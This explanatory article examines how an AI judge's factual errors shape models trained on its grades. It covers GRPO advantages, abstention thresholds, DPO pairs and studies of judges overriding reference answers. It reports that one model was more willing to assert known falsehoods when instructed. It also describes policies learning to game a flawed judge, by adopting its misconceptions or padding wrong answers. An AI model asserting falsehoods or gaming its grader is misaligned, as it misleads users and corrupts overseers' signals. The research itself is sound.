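# How an AI judge's factual mistakes pass into models trained on its honesty grades

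## How does an AI judge grade honesty?

An AI judge is a large language model that grades text from another language model. Researchers began using AI judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a sample answer, often miss fluency, coherence and creativity. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), adds that a judge can adapt its criteria to the task and explain its grades. Developers also train models on these grades. An error then changes the graded model, as well as misinforming anyone who reads a ranking of models.

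The model being trained is called the policy, or the student in some papers. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to the same question, a grader gives each answer a number, called the reward, and an update to the policy's weights makes the answers with higher rewards more probable. The reward comes with no explanation, so if the grader marks down a correct answer, the policy receives the same signal as it would for a wrong one.

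Graders differ in the information they use. An answer key is a program that compares the policy's answer with stored correct strings, without using a model. A reference-guided judge is a language model that sees the question, the policy's answer and a correct answer. *TruthRL* (2025), a method for training models to be truthful, uses this kind of judge, and the first rule in the judge's prompt is to always treat the supplied answer as correct. The judge's own opinion should therefore not affect the grade. A reference-free judge sees only the question and the policy's answer. This makes it suitable for the many questions that have no written correct answer, but Li and colleagues note that it grades poorly in fields where it lacks the relevant knowledge.

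That knowledge is the judge's parametric belief, meaning what a model treats as true from its weights alone. A grader can also search first, as in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), where the reward depends on retrieved evidence. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, uses "belief" for a fact that a model has taken in consistently and that guides its answers, so the word need not imply an inner life. A consistent false belief is a misconception, unlike a random slip, which disappears on the next attempt.

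### Honesty, accuracy and judged accuracy

A speaker who is mistaken can be honest but inaccurate. *Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for AI that does not lie, calls a system truthful if its statements match the world and honest if they match its own beliefs. The paper suggests that full honesty might be achievable, but that a system making many statements will almost inevitably get some wrong. Below, "accuracy" means how well a statement matches the world.

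A judge brings in another relation, the match between the statement and what the judge believes. This is judged accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* gives, as its example of something a model might believe, that the Great Wall of China served mainly symbolic purposes. The main purpose was in fact defence. Suppose a reference-free judge holds the false view and grades a policy's statement about the wall:

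| What the policy believes | What the policy states | Honest? | Accurate? | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Defence | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| Symbolism | Symbolism | Yes | No | Accept |
| Defence | Symbolism | No | No | Accept |
| Symbolism | Defence | No | Yes | Reject |

The judge's verdict depends only on what the policy states. This judge rewards both the sincere mistake and the lie, but not the policy that is both honest and right. If the judge had the correct belief about the wall, its verdicts would match the accuracy column, but it would still give the lie and the sincere mistake the same grade because they consist of the same words.

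A judge that reads only text has just the statement and its own beliefs to work with. It cannot inspect the world, so it checks accuracy against its own beliefs. It cannot inspect the policy's beliefs either, so to call a statement dishonest it must assume that its own view is correct and that the policy shared this view but said otherwise. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says more generally that researchers can sometimes examine a model's internals to find out what it assesses as true, and that where they cannot, the concept of honesty is "operationally undefined". A small exception is self-contradiction, which a judge can spot without any outside fact. The judge in *TruthRL* must give zero to any self-contradictory answer.

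So when a developer asks a text-only judge to grade honesty, the grades mostly reflect whether the judge thinks the answers are accurate. How well these grades substitute for real honesty grades depends on how often the judge is right, and on which questions.

### From a written principle to a reward

Basing a reward on a model's reading of a written rule goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 short principles for the reinforcement learning stage. The policy, which is the model being trained, produced two responses to a provocative prompt. A second model, called the feedback model, was given the conversation, one principle drawn at random, and the two responses as options (A) and (B). The researchers took the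 probability the feedback model gave each letter and scaled the pair to sum to one. They combined 182,831 of these comparisons with human comparisons for helpfulness to train a preference model, a network that scores a single response, and used its score as the reward.

Two of the 16 principles mention honesty. One is to choose the response that is "the most helpful, honest, and harmless", and the other lists the same qualities in a different order. Principles were drawn at random, so about one comparison in eight used one of these two. Neither principle lists any facts, so if two responses disagreed about a date, the feedback model could rely only on what it had learned in training. This may not have mattered much in 2022, because the prompts were meant to provoke harmful replies and the AI labels were meant to measure harmlessness.

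Bai and colleagues also saw early signs that a model's criticisms need checking. In a separate stage of their method, a model criticised its own responses and then revised them. The criticisms were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still less harmful, so the bad criticisms did little damage there. They would probably do more damage when a model grades factual answers, because the grade then depends entirely on the criticism.

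Later principles kept the same form. Anthropic (2023) asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and drew up 75 principles from the results. One is to choose the response that is "as reliable, honest, and close to the truth as possible". Applying it again depends on the model's own judgment of what is true.

It is harder to establish how current models are trained. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the company's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, asks for high standards of honesty and, according to its preface, plays a crucial role in training. Elsewhere Anthropic says its alignment training uses documents in line with the constitution, chat data that shows good responses to difficult questions, and a diverse set of training environments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released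 on 1 September, says that post-training aimed at behaviour in line with the constitution. The card's section on training data and process doesn't mention an honesty grader, a grading prompt or a reward, so it doesn't show whether a judge marked factual claims during training, whether that judge saw correct answers, or how strict it was.

The same card gives much more detail about tests of the finished model, which produce separate results for honesty and accuracy, neither of which could be inferred from the other. On honesty, Mythos 5.1 is more likely than recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert claims it knows to be false, when it judges the falsehood to be fairly harmless. On accuracy, when it answers factual questions with no sources to consult, it abstains (answers "I don't know") less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives both more correct and more incorrect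 answers.

Developers of narrower systems describe their rewards in more detail. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), from Peking University and Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, trained a model against hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods. They converted questions from TriviaQA, a quiz collection that comes with answers, into open-ended ones, and for long answers they used a reward for staying faithful to a source text. In both cases, the grader can check answers against something outside its own memory. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that writes research reports and gets most of its reward from a judge, which marks each report against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. Because a large model would have been too slow and expensive as the judge, the developers had a strong model score sample reports and explain its scores, then trained a smaller judge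 on those scores and explanations. The rubrics cover the general quality of reports rather than honesty specifically, but if the strong model misjudged a factual point, the smaller judge could learn the error before it graded any reports in training.

### Reading a verdict from a prompt

A typical reference-free grading prompt is very short. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used one to train policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters that either answer a short factual question or abstain. The prompt opens: "Here is a trivia question and a proposed answer. Is the proposed answer correct?" This is followed by the question, the policy's answer, and an instruction to reply with one word, Yes or No. The reference-guided version adds a line with the correct answer.

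Yue and Vance do not simply take the word that the judge writes. A language model produces text by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and they use the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at the first token of the reply:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "No" 0.03, with the remaining 0.25 spread over other tokens, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.03) = 0.96. The judge accepts an answer if its score is above a set threshold. An accepted answer gets a reward of 1, a rejected one gets 0, and "I don't know" gets 0.5. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" whenever the judge accepts the policy's answer more than half the time. If the judge were perfect, this would be the same as the policy being right more than half the time, but because the judge makes mistakes, training rewards judged accuracy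 instead of accuracy.

The judge's mistakes depend heavily on the cut, the score an answer needs to earn a reward. Yue and Vance tested a judge built on Qwen3.5-9B with answers that the policy, Llama-3.1-8B, gave before training to questions about the most popular subjects in PopQA, a collection of short factual questions. At the obvious cut of 0.5, the judge accepted 80% of all the answers and 49% of the wrong ones. Rewarding a wrong answer is a false accept, and with this many of them a policy never learns to abstain. Raising the cut to 0.982 reduced false accepts to 2% of wrong answers, but the judge then refused to reward 56% of the right answers, errors known as false rejects. One of these was "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which the judge scored at 0.96. Yue and Vance name their stricter cuts after the share of answers accepted, so they call 0.982 the 35% cut.

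Making the prompt stricter worked less well than raising the cutoff. The judge still accepted 76% of Llama's answers when told to say Yes only if it was certain the answer was fully correct.

Any judge would make many of the false rejects seen at a high cut, because it accepts fewer answers than are right. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share A of all answers, it must reject at least 1 − A/ρ of the right ones. For Llama, ρ was 0.83 and A was 0.37, so the judge had to reject at least about 55% of the right answers. That accounts for nearly all of the observed loss, but the judge's beliefs determined which right answers it rejected.

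*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that judges' scores are known to be overconfident and are not probabilities, so a score of 0.96 does not mean a 96% chance of being right. Bai and colleagues had found their feedback model's probabilities reasonably well calibrated, but this was on choices between two responses, and when they let the model reason in writing first, the probabilities ran close to 0 or 1. In any case, a cutoff filters only by the judge's confidence, so a cutoff of 0.982 lets through a false answer that the judge scores at 0.99.

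### Misconceptions, stale facts and inventions

Strictness aside, a judge's factual errors come from three sources, and they call for different remedies.

Misconceptions are the simplest kind of mistake. A judge that has wrongly learned that the Great Wall was built for symbolism will accept "symbolism" and reject "defence" however the question is worded, so every training pass over the question rewards the same wrong answer.

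A stale fact is a belief that was true when the judge's training data ended but no longer is. Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed the name back to Astana in 2022. A judge whose data ended in 2021 would have good reason to reject "Astana", but would be wrong. Even newly released models can have stale facts. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of the two models it released that September, so either one, used as a judge without a way to look things up, would have started at least two months out of date.

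The remaining source of mistakes is invention, where the judge objects to or approves a claim without a settled belief about it. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well judges choose between pairs of research reports, contains a clear case. Two reports on China's top-grossing films correctly gave the takings of *Nezha 2* as 154.46 yi yuan. A yi is a hundred million, so the figure is about 15.4 billion yuan, or 2.1 billion dollars. In one report, two judges, Qwen3-235B and Gemini, read yi as "billion", which made the sum ten times too large, and called it fabricated. They accepted the identical figure in the other report. *DeepResearch RewardBench* attributes the error to the judges' knowledge. That seems only partly right, since a settled misconception about the unit should have led them to reject the figure in both reports.

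A judge can also approve wrong answers. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on factual questions with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as a reference-guided judge, and cautions that a less capable judge may pass very long, wrong answers. The model being trained would then learn to write at length. The judge's prompt in that set-up includes the correct answer, so the warning applies even to judges that don't need to rely on memory.

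## How does one mistaken verdict change a model?

Training compares the reward for each answer with the rewards for the policy's other answers to the same question, so the effect of a wrong verdict depends on those other answers as well as on what the judge treats as true.

### From verdicts to an update

*TruthRL* and Yue and Vance both train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models. The policy writes a group of answers to each question, 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and eight in Yue and Vance's training, and the grader scores them. Two steps follow:

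1. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The result is the answer's advantage.
2. An update to the weights makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Larger advantages push harder.

As a formula:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

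Because of the subtraction, the advantages in a group add up to zero, so one answer can gain only if others lose. A reward of 0.5 can also count for or against an answer, depending on the rewards the rest of the group received.

Most set-ups add a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which lowers the training objective more the further the policy's probabilities move from those of the untrained model. A reward therefore has to outweigh the penalty to change an answer. *DeepSeekMath* gave the penalty a weight of 0.04, and Yue and Vance gave it 0.2. When they removed it, between 22% and 94% of the policies' answers to new questions changed.

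### The same misconception in different groups

In this invented example, a judge wrongly treats Sydney as the capital of Australia instead of Canberra. The rewards are Yue and Vance's, with 1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection and 0.5 for "I don't know". The policy writes eight answers, and the table gives the advantage of each kind of answer in four possible groups.

| The policy's eight answers | Canberra | Sydney | "I don't know" |
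|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Canberra, 2 Sydney, 1 "I don't know" | −0.73 | +1.60 | +0.44 |
| 3 Canberra, 4 Sydney, 1 "I don't know" | −1.21 | +0.94 | −0.13 |
| 7 Canberra, 1 "I don't know" | −0.38 | none given | +2.65 |
| 8 Canberra | 0 | none given | none given |

In the top row the rewards add up to 2.5, so the mean is 0.31. The standard deviation is 0.43, and each "Sydney" gets (1 − 0.31) / 0.43 = +1.60. A judge that knew the capital would produce advantages of exactly the same size with opposite signs: +0.73 for Canberra, −1.60 for Sydney and −0.44 for "I don't know". (These figures use the standard deviation that divides by eight. Dividing by seven, as some formulas do, would shrink them all by about 6% without changing a sign.)

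The mistaken judge pushes the policy towards Sydney here, and also slightly towards abstention, because the five rejected Canberra answers bring the mean below 0.5. If Sydney becomes more common and a later group looks like the second row, the mean will rise above 0.5 and training will start to make "I don't know" less likely too.

In the third row, no answer is "Sydney", so only "I don't know" scores higher than the rejected "Canberra", and the policy learns to abstain on a question it was getting right. *TruthRL* calls a group "pro-abstention" if it contains only wrong answers and abstentions. A judge with a misconception turns a group of right answers and abstentions into one of these. *KARL* (2026), another method for teaching models when to abstain, reports that pro-abstention groups dominate what a policy learns about abstaining.

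This result depends on the reward for abstaining. *TruthRL* also tested a two-valued reward, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. With that reward, the judge in the example would give all eight answers in the third row −1, and the policy would learn nothing from them. But this reward scores admitting ignorance the same as a wrong answer, and in the *TruthRL* experiments the policy trained with it almost entirely stopped admitting ignorance.

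In the last row, the judge makes the same mistake eight times, so every reward is 0, every advantage is 0, and the policy doesn't change. A correct judge would have given eight rewards of 1, which would also have left the policy unchanged.

### Why a lone answer gets such a large push

The +2.65 in the third row is the square root of seven. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when all but one of the G answers in a group earn the same reward, the remaining answer's advantage is √(G − 1) in size, however large or small the difference in reward. A lone "Sydney" among seven Canberras would earn 1 instead of 0.5, but its advantage would also be +2.65.

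The division by the standard deviation causes this. Without it, the lone "I don't know" would get +0.44 and the lone "Sydney" +0.88, so the larger reward would have a larger effect. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises the division for giving questions unequal weight, and its variant of GRPO leaves the division out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that, for large groups with rewards of 0 or 1, the division gives an improvement on a question a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers that earn a reward of 1. The weight is 2 when half the answers earn it and about 10 when one in a hundred does.

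A mistaken verdict can have an unusually strong effect on a question where the policy almost always gives the same answer, and that answer is often correct. If the policy gives even one stray "Sydney" or "I don't know", the judge can mistakenly reward it.

### Misconceptions and random slips

A judge that rejects one "Canberra" by accident does less harm. Suppose all eight answers are "Canberra" and a judge that normally accepts this answer rejects one copy. Seven copies get +0.38 and one gets −2.65. Because all eight are the same text, their effects on its probability add up to zero. In groups with different answers, the effects of accidental errors don't cancel as neatly, but the errors fall on different answers each time training returns to the question.

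Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied random errors of this kind with a simplified mathematical model of GRPO. In their model, the direction of learning depends on J, the share of right answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If J is positive, the policy improves, and noise mostly affects how long this takes. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code while flipping verdicts at chosen rates, and found that training switched from raising its accuracy to lowering it as J fell below about 0.

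Averaged over many questions, even Yue and Vance's judge at its strict cut looks safe by this measure, with a J of 0.42 (44% of right answers accepted, minus 2% of wrong ones). But on the invented question about Australia, the judge accepts every "Sydney" and none of the right answers, so J is −1 each time the question comes up. Yue and Vance's training ran for 120 steps of 32 questions, drawn from a set of 750, so each question came up about five times.

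A judge's grades can therefore improve a model overall while making it worse on particular questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders in reinforcement learning, similarly distinguishes random errors, which mostly slow learning, from systematic errors tied to particular inputs, which either gradually reduce accuracy or do limited damage.

### Rewards choose among existing answers

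A judge's false belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia can teach the policy a falsehood, a refusal or nothing. Yue and Vance point out that a reward can only select among answers the policy already gives, so the judge can reward "Sydney" only if the policy produces that answer. The model of Rad and colleagues has the same limit, since a kind of answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

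Few plausible answers have a probability of exactly zero, so even an unlikely falsehood may be sampled. If the policy says "Sydney" 5% of the time, a group of eight answers has about a 34% chance of containing it at least once. Over five visits to the question, the chance rises to about 87%, assuming the policy otherwise stays the same. A single group of 64 has a 96% chance. Larger groups are more likely to include rare correct answers, but also more likely to include a falsehood that the judge mistakenly rewards.

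However, the model uses the same weights for every question, so an update for one question can change its answers to another. The group of eight "Canberra" answers produces no update by itself, but updates from other questions may make the model slightly more likely to say "I don't know". The next group of answers to the same question may then include the one abstention that the mistaken judge rewards heavily.

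Who is right, the judge or the policy, determines what the reward favours. In the table below, the policy's usual answer is the one it gives most of the time:

| Who is right? | Policy's usual answer | Judge's belief | Verdict on the usual answer | What the reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Canberra | Canberra | Accept | The right answer |
| Judge only | Sydney | Canberra | Reject | Canberra if the policy sometimes says it, and otherwise abstention |
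| Policy only | Canberra | Sydney | Reject (a false reject) | Sydney if the policy sometimes says it, and otherwise abstention |
| Neither, same mistake | Sydney | Sydney | Accept (a false accept) | The falsehood |
| Neither, different mistakes | Melbourne | Sydney | Reject | Sydney if the policy sometimes says it, and otherwise abstention |

In both the "judge only" and "policy only" cases, the policy's usual answer fails and another response does better, so the policy gets the same training signal in both. When the two models hold different mistaken beliefs, a policy that ends up abstaining has reached a sensible result by accident, because the judge correctly rejected Melbourne as the capital while believing in another wrong answer.

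Yue and Vance found that false accepts mostly affect the training question, while false rejects concentrated on one kind of question can make a model refuse new questions of that kind.

### When does answering pay?

With Yue and Vance's rewards, abstaining always earns 0.5, while the expected reward for answering equals a, the chance that the judge accepts the answer. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward only when a is above 0.5.

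The threshold for answering depends on the rewards. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −λ and abstaining earns 0, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when a − λ(1 − a) is above 0, so a must exceed λ/(1 + λ). Statisticians know this as Chow's rule. The reward in *TruthRL* has λ = 1, so its threshold is also 50%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps +1 and −1 for right and wrong answers but makes the reward for "I don't know" adjustable. Raising that reward from 0 to 0.5 would move the threshold from 50% to 75%.

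When the judge makes mistakes, a policy that is right with probability q has this chance of acceptance:

a = q × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − q) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

At the ordinary threshold of 0.5, Yue and Vance's judge accepted 49% of wrong answers, and their other figures imply that it accepted about 86% of right ones. A policy that is right one time in five would have a 56% chance of having its answer accepted, so it would score higher on average by guessing than by abstaining. At the strict threshold of 0.982, even a policy that is always right would have only a 44% chance, so it would score higher on average by abstaining.

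The policy can still answer some questions at the strict cut, because the judge accepts right answers more often on some questions than on others. Each question forms its own group, and the policy earns more than 0.5 by answering the questions where this judge tends to accept answers. The policy therefore learns when to answer partly from the judge's pattern of confidence.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the threshold on school mathematics with a small Qwen model, using correct reference answers and GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered. They varied the penalty for wrong answers, then shifted the rewards so that a wrong answer earned 0. In both runs where the expected reward for answering was 0.78 times the certain reward for abstaining, the model ended up claiming ignorance on almost every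 question. In the single run at 0.94, it kept answering, although under the simple rule it should have stopped.

Bottman and Oblomkov explain such survivals by improvement during training, since answering earns more reward than abstaining if the model becomes accurate enough before it stops attempting answers. They didn't run the control that would confirm this for abstention, but on a logic task they compared a real checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at the model's original success rate, regardless of their quality. Below the threshold, five of nine runs with the checker stayed honest, and all nine lottery runs collapsed. When the judge has a misconception, becoming more accurate about the question doesn't increase the policy's reward, because the judge will keep rejecting the right answer. The policy can raise its reward above 0.5 only by adopting the judge's mistake.

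Dividing by the standard deviation can also move the threshold. Che and colleagues show that once a policy answers so rarely that a group contains at most one answer, the size of the penalty no longer matters and the threshold becomes one half. With a penalty of 4.5, the designer intends the policy to answer only when its confidence is above 82%, but training on these groups would encourage it to answer whenever its confidence is above 50%. The rewards used by *TruthRL* and by Yue and Vance avoid this problem because their threshold is already one half.

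A developer also can't rely on the KL penalty to undo too much abstention. The effects of the reward and the penalty on the policy both shrink with p(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering at all. When the model answers one question in a thousand, this factor is about 0.001, so the policy barely moves in either direction. Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard questions for which answering everything would lose points. They used a relative of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. On 500 easier questions outside the training set, the median probability of answering fell from almost 1 to below 0.01 within ten steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a single run, a larger model did recover, but only after more than 6,000 steps. The grading was correct in these experiments,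 so the collapse came from the reward design, but a judge that wrongly rejects many answers lowers the expected reward for answering and could start the same collapse.

### Preference pairs and reward models

Some developers turn verdicts into preferences instead of using them directly as rewards. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training example is a question with two answers, one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the answer marked as better relative to the other, with the starting model as the reference point.

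Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used DPO to make models more accurate in biographies and medical answers. They scored several responses to each prompt for truthfulness, then marked the higher-scoring response in every possible pair as better, dropping ties. For one of the scores, which used no outside source, they turned each claim into a question, had a language model answer it 20 times, and used the share of the most common answer as a measure of confidence. Training on these scores improved accuracy overall, but a false claim that the model repeats consistently would get a high score.

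This procedure gives much the same results as GRPO when applied to the invented verdicts about Australia. Five answers of "Canberra", two of "Sydney" and one of "I don't know" make 28 pairs, of which 11 are ties. "Sydney" beats "Canberra" in ten of the other 17, "I don't know" beats "Canberra" in five, and "Sydney" beats "I don't know" in two. Seven answers of "Canberra" and one of "I don't know" give seven untied pairs, all favouring "I don't know", and eight answers of "Canberra" give none. But DPO usually takes its pairs from the starting model, so a falsehood that is missing from the original samples can't appear later and earn a reward, as it can in GRPO.

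Verdicts can also train a reward model, which then grades the policy in the judge's place, as the preference model did in *Constitutional AI*. *DeepSeekMath* trained its reward model on verdicts from a rule that checked answers. If a judge supplies the verdicts, its mistake about Australia becomes a training label, and the reward model may extend it to questions the judge never graded. A reward model also gives graded scores instead of 0 or 1, so eight answers that all say Canberra in slightly different words could receive slightly different rewards. The policy would learn nothing from eight identical rewards, but GRPO would divide these small differences by an equally small standard deviation, and the resulting full-sized advantages would train the policy to prefer some wordings over others.

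## Do judges grade by what they believe?

In the example about Australia, the judge rewarded whatever matched its own belief. A real judge might behave differently, because a reference-guided judge could follow the correct answer in its prompt instead of its own belief, and a reference-free judge could accept anything that sounds reasonable, including answers it would never give. A misconception can only pass into the policy if it affects verdicts, so several research groups have set a judge's belief against something else and recorded which one the verdict followed.

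### References that contradict the judge

Reference-guided judges make a good test because their instructions clearly tell them to grade by the reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and checked whether thirteen judges still graded by the reference. They drew 1,000 questions each from NaturalQuestions-Open (questions people typed into Google), PopQA and SciQ (school science), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes questions about facts that change over time.

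Every question came with two references, the original and the swapped one. GPT-4o wrote a full-sentence answer to match each, which gave four combinations. For a question about the number of University of California schools, they were:

| Reference in the prompt | Answer to grade | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (original) | There are 10 | Correct |
| 10 (original) | There are 126 | Incorrect |
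| 126 (swapped) | There are 126 | Correct |
| 126 (swapped) | There are 10 | Incorrect |

With N questions, a judge gives 2N verdicts under each kind of reference, and its accuracy is:

accuracy = (matching answers accepted + non-matching answers rejected) / 2N

Lee and colleagues subtract a judge's accuracy with swapped references from its accuracy with the original ones. The difference is zero for a judge that always follows the reference. A judge that ignores the reference and always grades by the real answer scores 100% with the originals and 0% with the swaps, and one that rejects every answer scores 50% with both.

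The researchers made the swaps in several ways. A random swap uses an answer of the same type from another question, so one person's name replaces another's. A plausible swap is a believable wrong answer that GPT-5 wrote. They asked all thirteen judges whether each plausible swap was the right answer, and kept only the ones that no judge endorsed.

Most judges did badly, and they did worst on SciQ. The table shows their results for random swaps on that dataset, in per cent. The last two columns cover only the swapped references, and the final one is the share of original answers that the judge accepted even though they contradicted the reference.

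| Judge | Accuracy, original references | Accuracy, swapped references | Accepts the matching answer | Accepts the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 76.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B with thinking | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 76.0 |

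The judges behaved in quite different ways that the accuracy figures don't show. When the reference was swapped for a wrong one, GPT-4o rejected nearly every answer. It acted as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and its own belief, which was impossible once the two conflicted. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B accepted the original answer more often than the one that matched the reference, so they followed their beliefs over their instructions. The small Qwen model with thinking accepted answers that agreed with either the reference or its own belief. In training, a judge that behaved like GPT-4o would deny reward to good answers, while one that behaved like the small Qwen model would reward answers that match its own misconceptions.

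Larger size didn't reduce the gap. On NaturalQuestions-Open, it was 30 points for Qwen-2.5-32B and 24 for the 7-billion-parameter version. Built-in reasoning helped more. Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points on SciQ, while its reasoning version lost 14 and GPT-5 lost 2. All thirteen judges date from 2024 or 2025, so newer reasoning models may well follow references as closely as GPT-5 did. But developers often choose small, fast judges for training and read the verdict from the first token, as Yue and Vance did, and such judges are more like the weaker ones in the table than the top one.

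### Is belief really the cause?

Swapped references are unusual in a prompt and could have confused the judges. To test this, Lee and colleagues took the questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The gap almost disappeared on NaturalQuestions-Open. This is evidence against confusion, because the judges could grade against a swapped reference when it agreed with their own answer.

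The same result also suggests that belief doesn't always override the reference. In the control, the original reference is the one that contradicts the judge. If the judges had always graded by belief, accuracy would have dropped under the original references and the gap would have become strongly negative. The gap stayed near zero, so the judges seem to have graded about as well against a reference they disagreed with as against their own answer. Their beliefs on these questions were probably weaker, and some of the disagreements were slight. For example, when asked for the word that means separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism", while the reference was "separationism".

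This is the case that matters for a developer with a good answer key, because the key is right and the judge is wrong. The result looks much less alarming than the drop on SciQ, where the judge's beliefs were correct and the references were absurd. But a gap is only a difference between two accuracies, and a judge with a firm misconception might still behave as GPT-4o did on SciQ.

Other comparisons suggest that the strength of the belief matters. For questions about people, Lee and colleagues replaced the reference answer with either a very famous name or a very obscure one, ranked by Wikipedia page views. Famous names produced much larger gaps for every judge. A model has learned a lot about Dwayne Johnson, including, in effect, that he didn't play the Elephant Man, but it has learned little that would count against an obscure name. The gap was also smaller for facts that change quickly.

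The plausibility of the reference also matters. Llama-3.3-70B lost 33 points on NaturalQuestions-Open with random swaps but under 4 with plausible ones, although it had endorsed none of the plausible ones beforehand. So a judge will often follow a reference it disagrees with if the reference is believable. GPT-4o did this less often, losing 22 points on SciQ even with plausible swaps.

### Telling the judge to follow the reference

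Lee and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with better prompts, using GPT-4o. Their standard prompt was the grading template that OpenAI published with SimpleQA, a widely used set of factual questions. The table gives the gap in percentage points, and a smaller gap is better.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | NaturalQuestions-Open, random | PopQA, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 37.3 | 27.1 |
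| Told to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 22.5 | 18.5 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 33.3 | 25.9 |
| Chain of thought | 66.2 | 17.8 | 40.3 | 15.7 |
| Chain of thought, majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 42.7 | 16.7 |

Directly instructing the judge to rely on the reference helped in every case but left most of the gap. The judge prompt in *TruthRL* has a similar rule. These results suggest that such a rule reduces the influence of the judge's belief but doesn't remove it.

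Chain of thought, where the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, helped with plausible swaps and on PopQA, but on SciQ with random swaps it made the gap 17 points worse. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases that GPT-4o had graded correctly under the standard prompt and incorrectly after reasoning. In all 50, the model's written reasoning relied on its own knowledge over the reference. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, with the actor Bing Russell as the swapped reference. The judge wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the answer repeated the mistake, and that the answer should have been Shere Khan. It was right about the book, but the prompt had asked it to grade against the reference. Writing out its reasoning lets a judge recall what it knows, which improves its verdicts when it has no reference but can lead it to override one it was told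 to use.

### A study in which disbelief made little difference

A September 2026 experiment by Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, suggests the opposite. Nine models turned short database entries into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. Some entries were facts about Czech or Slovak life, some were fictional, and some were counterfactual, with names or dates replaced by others of the same kind. One counterfactual entry dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 instead of 1620. Judges scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the entry, whether or not the entry was true.

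The researchers also had human scores for 540 of these sentences. They separately asked two judges, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview and Kimi K3, to label every sentence as factual, fictional or counterfactual. If a judge penalises what it disbelieves, it should grade the sentences it labelled counterfactual more harshly than the humans did.

Neither judge graded by what it believed. Kimi scored the sentences it labelled counterfactual 0.33 points lower than those it labelled factual, but humans scored them 0.57 points lower, so these sentences really were worse. DeepSeek's difference was 0.10 points, within the margin of error, and the humans' was 0.05.

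This is good evidence about the task Kochelka and colleagues set, but the judges' beliefs had little chance to affect their grades in that task. The facts were obscure, and the judges could hardly tell which were true. DeepSeek called 45% of the counterfactual sentences factual, and Kimi called 44% of the factual ones counterfactual. Lee and colleagues found the smallest effects where beliefs were probably weak, and the beliefs here were weaker still. The judges also had to compare each sentence with an entry they were given, rather than label it "correct", a word that encourages a model to consider what is true in the world.

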